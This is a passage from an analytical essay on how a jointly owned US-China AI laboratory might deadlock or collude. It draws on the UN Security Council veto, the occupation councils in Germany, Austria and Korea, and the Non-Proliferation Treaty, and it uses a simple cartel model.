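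The Council also issues statements that every member must support. It issued 34 press statements in 2025, against an average of 88 a year between 2013 and 2022. Formal presidential statements fell from an average of 22 a year in the 2010s to eight. Resolutions fell by only a quarter over roughly the same period. Statements and resolutions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that bad relations hinder agreement more under a rule that requires everyone's support than under one that requires only that no great power object.

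A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain and let a resolution pass without supporting it. In late 2025, China and Russia did this with two American resolutions they disliked, one creating a force to fight gangs in Haiti and the other endorsing a peace plan for Gaza. Abstaining let them avoid both responsibility for the policy and blame for stopping it. Members of a two-country council that decides by consensus, like the one in MIRI's draft, would not have this option unless its charter counted silence as consent.

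The Council could do little about the war in Ukraine because the war involved a permanent member. In 2025 it produced one short text on the war, which called for a swift end to the conflict. The text did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity, because Russia vetoed two amendments that would have strengthened the text. In a laboratory with two owners, nearly every important decision would similarly involve a party that holds a veto.

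Even routine appointments can stall. The Council's committees handle requests for exemptions from sanctions, among other things, and in 2025 the members did not agree on who would chair them until 29 May. No appointment round had taken so long since records began in 1979. In the meantime, each month's Council president dealt with urgent committee business, provided that no other member objected.

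### When a mandate runs out

Many of the Council's decisions expire unless its members agree to renew them. In two votes in the autumn of 2026, the members failed to agree.

For 35 years a UN mission monitored a ceasefire in Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975, and was meant to help prepare a referendum on the territory's future. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty, closed the mission in April 2027 and then set up a new political mission. The Council then rejected a Russian draft extending the mandate for a year, by three votes to one with eleven abstentions, so the United States did not have to use its veto. The mandate therefore ended the next day, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Neither government had proposed this, but it was closer to what Washington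 wanted, and a member has little reason to compromise when it can accept the result of a deadlock.

The vote on Iran in September concerned a different kind of default. France, Germany and Britain had brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 through the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under this clause the sanctions returned automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a Russian or Chinese veto could not prevent it. The clause did not protect monitoring in the same way, because the experts who checked compliance needed a new mandate each year. Russia and China, which dispute that the sanctions are in force at all, vetoed the mandate, although eleven members voted in favour, according to Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. The sanctions remained, but without the expert panel. A laboratory's charter could easily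 repeat this mistake by making a safety standard permanent but requiring the owners to renew its inspectors' budget every year.

### Vetoes that nobody casts

Official veto counts leave out what diplomats call the pocket veto, a threat that keeps a draft from coming to a vote or weakens it first. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities. In 2025, several months of efforts to pass a resolution or presidential statement on Myanmar's civil war failed, largely because China and Russia resisted. The efforts produced only one press statement, and no veto was recorded. At a 2026 debate summarised by the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate complained that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on his country, where 8,000 people had been killed since the 2021 coup.

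Nobody knows how common pocket vetoes are. A written record usually exists only if somebody circulates a draft, and members seldom do that unless they expect the draft to pass. Implied threats leave no trace, and a member can deny having made one. Counting vetoes therefore understates deadlock, probably most on issues where everyone already knows how the vote would go.

A council of two would probably record hardly any vetoes. Each member would know the other's position before the meeting, and with no elected members watching, neither would have much reason to force a vote on a draft it expected to lose. Outsiders could not tell from the voting record whether the two owners agreed or had stopped proposing things the other would reject.

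### Ways round the veto

The best-known workaround for the veto dates from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council could respond because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August, and the Council deadlocked. On 3 November the General Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it take up a matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting to keep the peace. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the vote is procedural.

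The Security Council has used the procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has invoked it five times. One result was a register of the damage Russia had done to Ukraine, which the Assembly recommended in November 2022 and the Council of Europe set up six months later. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, while the Security Council can bind every member, and Russia has ignored the Assembly's demands concerning Ukraine.

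The other workaround is a rule that Liechtenstein and several other countries proposed and the Assembly adopted on 26 April 2022. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of a veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The member that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself, though all have chosen to speak. The Assembly had held thirteen such debates by the end of 2025. It held another on 1 October 2026, after the veto on Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

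Security Council Report judges that the debates have made the veto more transparent without reducing its use. Seven drafts were vetoed in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. Embarrassment does not seem to deter a great power on a matter it cares about. It would deter the owners of a joint laboratory even less if nobody else had the right to hold a debate.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members obeyed the rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar found sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990, and since 1960 members have abstained under the rule extremely rarely. This is partly because "dispute" and "party" are vague, but the stronger reason is probably that every permanent member expects to be accused one day. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea in 2014, none of the other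 four permanent members objected that it should have abstained. In a two-member council, the rule would leave the accuser as the only voter, which the accused would never accept.

### The army that the UN never had

The Security Council mostly votes on texts, whereas a joint laboratory would have to pool valuable resources under one management. The UN came closest to such pooling with its plan for an army. Article 43 of the Charter called for every member to make armed forces available to the Council through special agreements. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, was to advise on the forces and direct them.

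In February 1946 the Council told the committee to work out what Article 43 meant in military terms. The committee reported on 30 April 1947, with many articles agreed and several in rival versions, according to the *Article 43* entry in the UN's official guide to its own practice. The Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles and then turned to the rest.

Negotiations over a UN military force got no further than Article 11, on how much each permanent member should contribute. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions that could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council. The American and British navies and long-range air forces were then far ahead of the others, so identical contributions would have limited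 every member to what the weakest could spare. Comparable contributions would have let Washington supply most of the ships and aircraft the force needed to reach distant places.

The Soviet delegation also would not consent to two articles on the overall size of the force unless it got its way on Article 11, so one dispute held up others. The owners of a shared laboratory would face the same problem if one brought mostly chips and the other mostly researchers. Identical contributions would waste what each did best, while contributions of equal value would require an agreed way to compare chips with researchers.

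The rival texts on withdrawing forces after an operation show that both sides understood the importance of the default. China, France, Britain and the United States accepted a version in which the Council would decide when the forces left, so any permanent member could have kept them in a country by vetoing every date. The Soviet version required the forces to leave within thirty to ninety days unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could have sent them home by vetoing an extension. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority and wanted forces to withdraw if the Council deadlocked.

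The Soviet Union sometimes sided with Britain and the United States. China and France wanted members to be free to take their troops back for self-defence or a national emergency, but the other three refused. The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947. In 1948 the committee was still arguing over how large contributions should be and where to station the forces between operations. In the same years the great powers were deadlocked over the American Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have removed the veto on punishing violators. The committee still exists, but no government has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

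Geib traces the Soviet position to an intense concern for sovereignty, formed by foreign intervention after the 1917 revolution and two German invasions. He adds that the American majority in the UN made the position understandable. Stalin was right when he said in November 1944 that the new organisation would work only if the great powers continued to act in unanimity, but the unanimity rule he insisted on could not make them agree.

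### Four commanders in Germany

After Germany's surrender, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each occupied a zone of the country and a sector of Berlin. Each commander held supreme authority in his own zone. On matters affecting Germany as a whole, the four commanders acted together as the Allied Control Council, whose decisions had to be unanimous.

The Control Council repealed Nazi laws and, in February 1947, formally abolished the state of Prussia, which none of its members wanted to keep. But it failed on the question that decided Germany's future, which was whether to treat the country as a single economic unit. The American, Soviet and British leaders had agreed to do so at the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, with central German departments for finance, transport, communications, trade and industry. France, which had not been at Potsdam and feared a strong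 Germany, vetoed the central departments that autumn.

Each commander therefore went on governing his zone alone. The zones developed different economies, parties and police forces, and a common government became harder to build the longer the disagreement lasted. Soviet and Western officials soon quarrelled over reparations as well. The United States and Britain merged the economies of their zones in January 1947 because they could do so without anyone else's consent.

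On 20 March 1948 the Soviet commander, Vasily Sokolovsky, walked out of the Allied Control Council after the Western powers had discussed the future of western Germany without his government, and the council never governed again. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, and the Soviet Union blockaded the land and water routes to western Berlin. By October 1949 Germany had split into two states.

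The same four powers also occupied Austria and ruled it through a council that needed unanimity. In June 1946 they agreed that ordinary Austrian laws would come into force after 31 days unless all four objected, so one occupier could no longer block a law alone. Austria kept a single government throughout the occupation, and the four powers left in 1955. Its smaller size and the national government it had elected in 1945 also helped.

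### The office that kept working

The Control Council's system for managing air traffic over Berlin surprisingly outlasted the council itself. Aircraft of all four powers used the crowded air above the city, and in late 1945 the council approved three air corridors linking it with the western zones. The council also set up the Berlin Air Safety Centre, where controllers from the four countries sat together and exchanged flight details.

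The centre stayed open when Sokolovsky walked out and throughout the blockade, while Western aircraft carried food and coal to the city against Soviet wishes. It closed only at the end of 1990, after Germany had reunited. The only other four-power body to last nearly as long was Spandau prison, which the four countries took monthly turns guarding until its last inmate died in 1987.

The centre could work because it decided so little. It did not settle who had a right to fly to Berlin, and if the Soviet controllers refused to guarantee a flight's safety, the aircraft generally flew anyway, at somewhat greater risk. A collision would have killed people on both sides, and a mistake over Berlin might have started a war. All four powers wanted to avoid this, so they could cooperate on air safety while continuing to dispute other matters.

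Controllers at the Berlin Air Safety Centre shared flight plans, but this worked only if pilots kept to them, and Soviet military pilots often flew in the area without notice. On 5 April 1948 a Soviet fighter hit a British airliner that was coming in to land in Berlin, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. Neither side closed the centre after the crash.

### Two members and one Korea

In August 1945 Soviet troops occupied northern Korea and American troops the south. That December the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed on a plan to reunite the country. Caprio, in *Доклады Международного конгресса ИИСАА. Т. 1*, a Russian volume of conference papers, calls the plan rather straightforward on its face. The two armies would form a Joint Commission, which would consult Korean "democratic" parties and social organisations and then help to set up a provisional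 government. Four powers would guide that government for up to five years under a trusteeship.

The Joint Commission in Korea is the closest case to a two-member council. It had two delegations and no chairman above them, and it could do nothing unless both agreed. It was also meant to build something new, as a laboratory would be, rather than just respond to events.

Most Koreans had expected independence after 35 years of Japanese rule, and trusteeship was deeply unpopular. The Communists opposed it at first but accepted the Moscow agreement in January 1946, while the right kept protesting. The procedural question of which groups the commission should consult therefore became a question of who would govern Korea. The left would dominate the new government if the commission consulted only groups that supported the agreement, while the right probably would if it consulted everyone.

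The commission held 24 meetings between 20 March and 6 May 1946. The head of the Soviet delegation, Terentii Shtykov, said at the start that his government wanted a friendly Korea so that nobody could use it as a base for attacking the Soviet Union. His delegation refused to consult anyone who had opposed trusteeship, and the American delegation would not agree to consult only the Communist Party and its allies. Weathersby writes in *The Division of Korea, 1945-1948, Post # 19* that the two sides kept restating irreconcilable positions.

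The American and Soviet delegations came fairly close to agreement once. The Soviets offered to consult parties that had opposed the agreement if they now declared their support for it. The Americans thought a party could sign such a declaration and still argue against trusteeship in public. Shtykov thought this defeated the purpose, because he wanted the opposition to stop. Caprio attributes the breakdown in May to this dispute over free speech.

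The next year shows how easily both powers could tolerate deadlock. William Langdon, the political adviser to the American commander in Seoul, urged Washington to agree with Moscow that both armies would leave by early 1947. The State Department decided to hold firm. On 18 May 1946 Dean Acheson, its acting head, told the Americans in Seoul that there would be no more meetings until the Soviet Union accepted freedom of expression, as Weathersby reports. Meanwhile each army kept running its half of the country and building up Korean allies there.

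The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed to reconvene the commission only after Marshall threatened, in the spring of 1947, to begin carrying out the Moscow agreement in the US zone. That April the two sides also compromised on consultation. According to Weathersby, any group could take part if it had not "fomented or instigated" active opposition to the commission's work.

The formula lasted a few weeks, because the commission had to apply it group by group and neither side had changed its aims. According to a United Nations record of a debate on Korea, 38 northern groups came forward, and 422 others, nearly all from the more fragmented south. The Soviet delegation proposed inviting only the thirty largest to a consultative body and taking written answers from the rest, but the Americans objected. By early July the Soviet delegation was also refusing local organisations and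 members of a committee that campaigned against trusteeship. Weathersby describes the proceedings as political theatre, with each delegation addressing an audience outside the room.

The final dispute was over 24 parties and organisations that the Soviet delegation had struck off the list. The American delegation calculated that removing them would leave up to 15 million Koreans, half of the population, unrepresented, though a high figure helped its case. The Soviet delegation replied that the groups could have taken part if their leaders had accepted the Moscow agreement without reservations. The commission's second session ended on 18 October 1947.

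Historians still argue about the blame. Shtykov blamed the Korean right. A commentary published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls this wrong and argues that the Soviet demand rested on a misreading of the Moscow agreement, which did not make support for trusteeship a condition of being consulted. But a better reading would hardly have saved the commission, because Moscow would not accept a hostile government on its border and Washington would not accept a Communist one. No list of parties could have satisfied both, a situation that *Veto Players* would call an empty winset.

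Washington had already taken the matter to the General Assembly, where it had a majority. The Assembly voted in November 1947 for elections under UN observation, but the Soviet Union refused to let the observers into the north, so only the south voted, in May 1948. Two Korean states were founded that August and September, and they went to war in June 1950.

The Joint Commission deadlocked without a formal veto. The two delegations could not agree on whom to consult about a Korean government, so they never discussed what that government should do. The owners of a laboratory could deadlock in the same way over which experts sit on its safety panel, if they could guess how each expert would decide.

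### When a member can act alone

Marshall's threat succeeded at least in bringing Molotov back to the table. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) uses a formal model to explain why such threats matter. It models bargaining between states with vetoes and conflicting interests when one of them is a superpower that could act without the others, alone or with an ally. In the model, this outside option helps the superpower reach agreements that others would otherwise veto, though the agreements usually fall short of what it wants most.

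Suppose that, on the 0–10 scale, a superpower wants the Council to act on a crisis at a strength of 8, while another permanent member prefers 2. If nobody can act without the Council, the default is 0 and the other member, like the cautious partner earlier, will accept nothing above 4. Now suppose the superpower can act alone at 8, but the expense and lost goodwill would be as bad for it as settling two points from its ideal. It will then accept any joint decision of 6 or more. The other member would rather have 6 and some influence over events than 8 and none, so they settle between 6 and 8.

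Something like this happened over Syria in 2013. After a chemical attack near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia then joined it in a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which the Council endorsed unanimously. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) noted that the episode fitted Voeten's argument well. The outside option can also replace the Council, as it did in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking for a vote because it expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one.

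In Korea the threat to act alone led to a meeting but no agreement, probably because the Soviet Union could act alone too. If the Americans set up a government in Seoul, Moscow could set one up in Pyongyang, and both were better off with this than risking the loss of the whole peninsula. Voeten's result holds only when one side has much more to fear from a breakdown than the other. When both sides can manage alone, a breakdown divides whatever they were supposed to run together.

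### What the working bodies had in common

| Body | Who had to agree | If they did not agree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Five permanent members | Usually no action, or a mandate lapses | Still works where no permanent member objects strongly |
| Military Staff Committee | The same five | No UN force, and each kept its own army | No force ever formed |
| Allied Control Council | Four occupiers of Germany | Each commander ruled his zone | Stopped in March 1948, Germany divided |
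| Council for Austria, from 1946 | The same four | Ordinary Austrian laws took effect | Lasted until 1955, Austria undivided |
| Berlin Air Safety Centre | The same four | Aircraft flew at greater risk | Worked until 1990 |
| Joint Commission on Korea | Two occupiers | Each army ran its half | Stopped in October 1947, Korea divided |

The same four governments ran a council that failed in Germany and one that lasted in Austria, so the number of members explains little. Each member's ability to act without the others explains more. The commanders in Germany and Korea each had territory, troops and an administration, so they could carry on without a common decision. In the air above Berlin, acting without agreement was more dangerous for everybody.

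The scope of the work mattered too. The Control Council and the Joint Commission had to decide who would hold power in a country, whereas the Air Safety Centre only had to pass on flight plans. The centre lasted even though Western flights into Berlin were exactly what the two sides were fighting over in 1948, because its members had separated a danger they shared from a dispute they could not settle. Some planners of international AI projects have drawn a similar lesson. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes giving countries other than the United States influence over only a few decisions and leaving daily management to Washington, partly to keep the project from stalling. This would lower the risk of deadlock by giving up equality, which China would probably not welcome.

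A laboratory with two equal owners probably could not have as narrow a remit as the Air Safety Centre had. Its owners would have to decide what to train and when a model is safe to use, which is much closer to choosing Korea's government than to exchanging flight plans. Goldstein and Salib's plan includes separate models and equal shares of inference compute to keep the two countries equal, but these would work rather like zones of occupation. Each owner would already have most of what it needed to continue alone, so neither would lose much at first by letting a joint decision fail.

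## How two powers could agree at everyone else's expense

The councils for Germany and Korea failed because their members could not agree, and Germans and Koreans suffered most as a result. A joint laboratory whose two owners agreed easily might be no better for outsiders. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. If they alone owned the most capable AI, they could decide between themselves who else could use it and on what terms.

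### Condominium, concert and alliance

During the Cold War, scholars and diplomats called this kind of arrangement a superpower condominium, in which two dominant powers manage world affairs together and divide the advantages. The historian Mastny, in *Superpower Diplomacy*, contrasts condominium with hegemony, domination by a single power. He uses condominium a little more broadly, for the predominance of several cooperating powers, "not necessarily two".

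The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued that great powers manage their relations with one another and also exploit their greater power over everyone else, according to a summary in the online publication E-IR. Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, discusses several forms this exploitation can take. A great power can dominate its own neighbourhood, two of them can divide the world into spheres of influence, or they can pursue common policies across the whole world in a concert or condominium. Bull thought that other states would tolerate such privileges only if the great powers accepted duties in return. In a 1980 essay, "The Great Irresponsibles?", he judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were failing to accept them.

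A concert usually has more members than a superpower condominium. The name comes from the regular consultation among Europe's great powers after 1815, which Humphreys's *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* describes as a set of institutionalised practices. With five members, a state that two of them want to pressure can hope for help from the other three. Allies promise to help each other, usually against a common enemy, whereas the partners in a condominium can be each other's main enemy. A legal condominium is a territory that two or more states rule jointly by treaty. A joint laboratory would resemble one in form, because two states would own it, but outsiders worry more about the superpower kind.

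### Why the owners might collude

The argument that a joint laboratory would end in collusion has four premises. A monopoly on advanced AI would produce gains that outsiders could not compete away. The United States and China would need only each other's consent to divide those gains. Even if they disagreed about much else, they would share an interest in benefiting at everyone else's expense. No outsider would be strong enough to punish them.

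The Security Council shows how unusual the second condition is. To pass a resolution there, the United States and China need seven other votes, and Britain, France or Russia can veto it. In a laboratory with two owners, they would need no one else's vote unless its founders gave votes to others.

The United States and China could collude without a secret plan. They might agree to sell access only to friendly governments, or to withhold the best models from everyone else on safety grounds. Each decision might be defensible at the time. Outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere safety rule from a commercial one, since both would deny them access to the model.

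### How patient the partners would have to be

Fearon's condition for a deal between governments, that keeping it must be worth more than cheating, also applies to firms in a price cartel, for which economists have a standard formula. Suppose *n* equal firms agree to charge a high price and together earn 1 a year, so that each earns 1/*n*. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes all the customers and earns almost 1 for a year. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again.

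Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. Keeping the bargain for ever is worth (1/*n*) / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1. The cartel therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, while five need 0.8, because each of the five has a smaller share to lose. The "year" stands for the time it takes to notice cheating. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, two equal firms would have almost seven years to notice it, as the two governments did when they shared equally in the earlier example, and five would have little more than two.

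Adding members to a council therefore tends to make deadlock more likely, as Tsebelis showed, but collusion harder to sustain.

The comparison with firms breaks down because a cheated firm can always cut its own price, while a government whose partner had secretly built a far better AI might have no way to retaliate. Suppose that cheating has a probability *p* of giving the cheater the whole prize permanently, and otherwise ends as it does for the firms. Two equal partners can then keep their bargain only if their discount factor δ is at least 1 / (2 × [1 − *p*]). If *p* is one half or more, they cannot keep it, however patient they are.

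Firms care only about their own profits, while rival governments care about how they rank against each other. If each government counted its rival's gains as its own losses, splitting the gains from collusion equally would be worth nothing to either.

| Partners | Lowest δ at which the bargain holds |
|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 0.5 |
| Five equal firms | 0.8 |
| Two governments, with a one-in-four chance that cheating wins for good | 0.67 |
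| Two governments, with a one-in-two chance that cheating wins for good | None |
| Two governments that each count half of the other's gain as a loss | 0.75 |
| Two governments that each count all of the other's gain as a loss | None |

On these figures, two governments that each fear the other will cheat are unlikely to collude against anyone else. A joint laboratory is meant to reduce that fear. If it worked as Goldstein and Salib intend, each side would know through inspections what the other was training and how many chips it had, and neither could get far ahead. Both would then find it easier to keep any bargain, including one to act as a cartel against outsiders.

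The formula gives the conditions under which collusion can last. It does not predict whether patient firms will collude or compete from the start. The best evidence on that choice comes from the nuclear age, when two governments held most of the world's most powerful weapons.

### Washington, Moscow and the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s, the prospect of a Chinese nuclear weapon alarmed President Kennedy. The Soviet Union had reasons to be alarmed too. It had promised China a sample bomb in 1957, withdrawn the promise in 1959 and then publicly fallen out with Beijing. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, used declassified documents to reconstruct what followed in a 2000–01 article in *International Security*.

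In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a treaty banning most nuclear tests. He also told Harriman to find out how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the two countries might limit or prevent China's nuclear development, and whether Khrushchev would act against it himself or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and did not take up the idea.

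The Johnson administration tried again in September 1964. The president and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear sites, but they were willing to explore joint action with Moscow. When McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador, the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on 16 October.

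Five years later the two superpowers swapped roles. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration did not encourage him. It had begun to see China as a counterweight to Moscow, and in February 1972 Nixon went to Beijing.

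These approaches are the best historical test of whether two dominant powers' interests coincide against a newcomer. Both superpowers disliked the Chinese bomb, and each was at some point willing to discuss using force to stop it. But their fears peaked at different times, and each had reason to think the other would gain more from an attack, since a third country that is dangerous to one rival is often useful to the other.

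In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already tested extensively and could go on testing underground, which was harder for a country new to nuclear weapons. China denounced the treaty as a fraud intended to preserve a nuclear monopoly. Most other governments signed it, partly because it would reduce radioactive fallout.

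### The 1973 agreement and the October war

In 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the two superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw that this would endanger other countries. Western Europe relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, and China had no protector. The promise would have weakened that threat and left both powers free to use nuclear weapons against other countries.

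Kissinger negotiated for a year to weaken the proposal, and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, did much of the drafting. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. Under Article IV, the two countries would begin urgent consultations with each other if relations between them, or between either of them and a third country, seemed to risk nuclear war. Article VI preserved their obligations to allies.

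Several allies still disliked the agreement. They feared that Washington would now consult Moscow before defending them, and most had learned of the text only shortly before the signing. The French government in particular suspected a move toward joint rule by the two superpowers. In August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Communist Party's Tenth Congress that the superpowers both contended and colluded, but contention was permanent and collusion "relative and temporary".

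Less than two months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and both halves of Zhou's description came true within a few days of each other. Kissinger flew to Moscow and wrote a ceasefire resolution with Brezhnev, without the countries that were fighting. The Security Council adopted it on 22 October by fourteen votes to none, with China refusing to take part in the vote. Two days later the ceasefire was breaking down, and Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to enforce it together, adding that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States refused and put its forces around the world on a higher nuclear alert.

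Moscow had made a similar offer in 1956, proposing joint military action to stop the British, French and Israeli invasion of Egypt. President Eisenhower turned it down, though his own financial pressure did much to make the British withdraw. Both times the superpowers wanted the fighting to end, but Washington did not want Soviet troops in the Middle East, so they could agree on a text more easily than on who would carry it out.

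Mastny describes an earlier version of the same pattern. In 1954 foreign ministers meeting in Berlin made no progress on Germany, which mattered greatly to both the United States and the Soviet Union. Later that year a conference in Geneva reached a settlement on Indochina, where both had less at stake. If he is right, the laboratory's two owners would collude most easily over countries that neither cares much about, including many of the poorest.

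### A treaty with two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most successful arrangement that the United States and the Soviet Union made for other countries. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, and every other state that joined promised not to acquire any.

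Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to help the other members use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, in return for the others' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty is usually described as a bargain between states with the weapons and states without them. India, which never joined, has long called it discriminatory.

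The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a different explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their formal model, the main deal is between the superpowers. When one superpower's friend acquires the bomb, much of the harm falls on the other superpower, so each is tempted to let its own friends go ahead. If both do, both face more nuclear-armed states. They do better by agreeing that each will hold back the countries under its influence, then using rewards and threats to bring in the rest of the world.

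The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations fits this fairly well. The Soviet Union's chief worry was West Germany, and the talks made little progress while Washington was planning a nuclear force to share with its European allies. After the United States gave up that plan, the two superpowers presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967. Washington later pressed even its friends South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons programmes.

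The superpowers also enforced the rule together at least once. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellite images confirmed the preparations, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled.

Outsiders also had some power. Non-nuclear states obtained changes to the drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the article on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. France and China stayed out until 1992. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea later did too.

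Most non-nuclear states also gained something from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it made their neighbours less likely to build a bomb. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without a vote. An arrangement that began as collusion can therefore leave many outsiders better off than no arrangement would. The treaty has been less successful in bringing about the disarmament it promised. The United States and Russia still hold more than four-fifths of the world's warheads, and no outsider has been able to make them disarm.

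Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by renouncing them. But nearly every country wants the better medicine, software and schools that AI could bring. A treaty that reserved frontier AI for some countries would therefore demand a larger sacrifice and would probably meet more resistance.

### What outsiders could withhold

The United States and China together already have 90 per cent of the world's computing power and 70 per cent of its best machine-learning researchers, according to Winter-Levy and Leicht's *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Divide* (2026). They warn that much of the world could end up in "technological vassalage". They are mainly concerned about middle powers such as France, India and Britain, which have capable governments and sizeable economies but cannot build frontier models on their own.

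These countries cannot protect themselves by stockpiling AI. A government can store oil or ammunition before a crisis, but it uses AI mostly by sending requests to computers that a foreign company runs. Some countries are building data centres at home to run foreign models, but Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that those models soon fall behind without updates from the provider, and that the chips wear out.

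A few middle powers control something that both superpowers need. MIRI notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines available only from the Dutch company ASML. Winter-Levy and Leicht consider ASML's position unusually strong because every advanced chip factory continuously needs its machines and expertise. By contrast, a country with a valuable store of data may be able to sell it only once.

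But a country with leverage may not be free to use it. When Washington restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, it drew in Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of that equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both countries as unwilling participants who were still resisting parts of the policy in 2025. A Dutch threat to withhold machines would also work slowly, since existing factories and data centres would keep running.

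Small countries with something to sell have so far benefited from the US–China rivalry. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies for keeping access to frontier AI: joining one superpower's camp, playing the two off against each other, or trying to build an independent industry. Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia court both superpowers. This strategy works only while the two compete. If they owned the best laboratory together, a government that Washington refused could no longer count on a better offer from Beijing.

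Competition between American and Chinese AI companies gives customers access to much cheaper models. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, reports that DeepSeek charged $0.14 for processing a million units of input text with one of its cheaper models, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. The two models are not equally capable, but many customers found the cheaper ones good enough. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the American share of traffic fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

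Goldstein and Salib's illustrative merger would join these two companies. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a university in Kenya or a ministry in Brazil can run its models without anyone's permission. A merged company might keep publishing weights, and other Chinese companies also publish theirs. But the merger would give both owners a say over one of the world's main sources of free models, and the American owner has worried for years about who uses them.

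Adapting frontier AI is a sensible strategy for countries that don't build it, but it assumes that someone will keep supplying the models, and a cartel of two suppliers might not. Some researchers think these countries should worry less about owning the frontier. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which help a country develop and use the technology in its own interests.

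### Equal shares for two

Goldstein and Salib's plan to divide inference compute equally would keep the two owners level but would not help anyone else. On Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure, each owner would have about 45 per cent of the world's computing power, and the remaining 190 or so countries would share 10 per cent. A country with 1 per cent of the total, a large share for an outsider, could run one forty-fifth as many copies of a model as either owner, even if it were given the weights.

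As equal owners, the United States and China would both sell versions of the same base model. If they competed for foreign customers, the price would fall towards the cost of running the chips, and the rest of the world would benefit. They could charge far more if they agreed on prices or divided the customers between them. The laboratory would give them a regular meeting place, joint accounts and full knowledge of each other's capacity, all of which cartels usually struggle to obtain.

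Goldstein and Salib don't propose this. They want to keep the peace between the two countries, which would be worth a great deal to everyone else too. But their article leaves the owners to set the terms on which other countries could use the models, and the owners would have a common interest in making those terms demanding.

MIRI's draft treaty raises a different problem, because its council would exist to stop dangerous AI and would have no product to sell. Other countries would join later, but the council would initially, "and perhaps ultimately", consist of the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites, a power that countries without a seat would lack.

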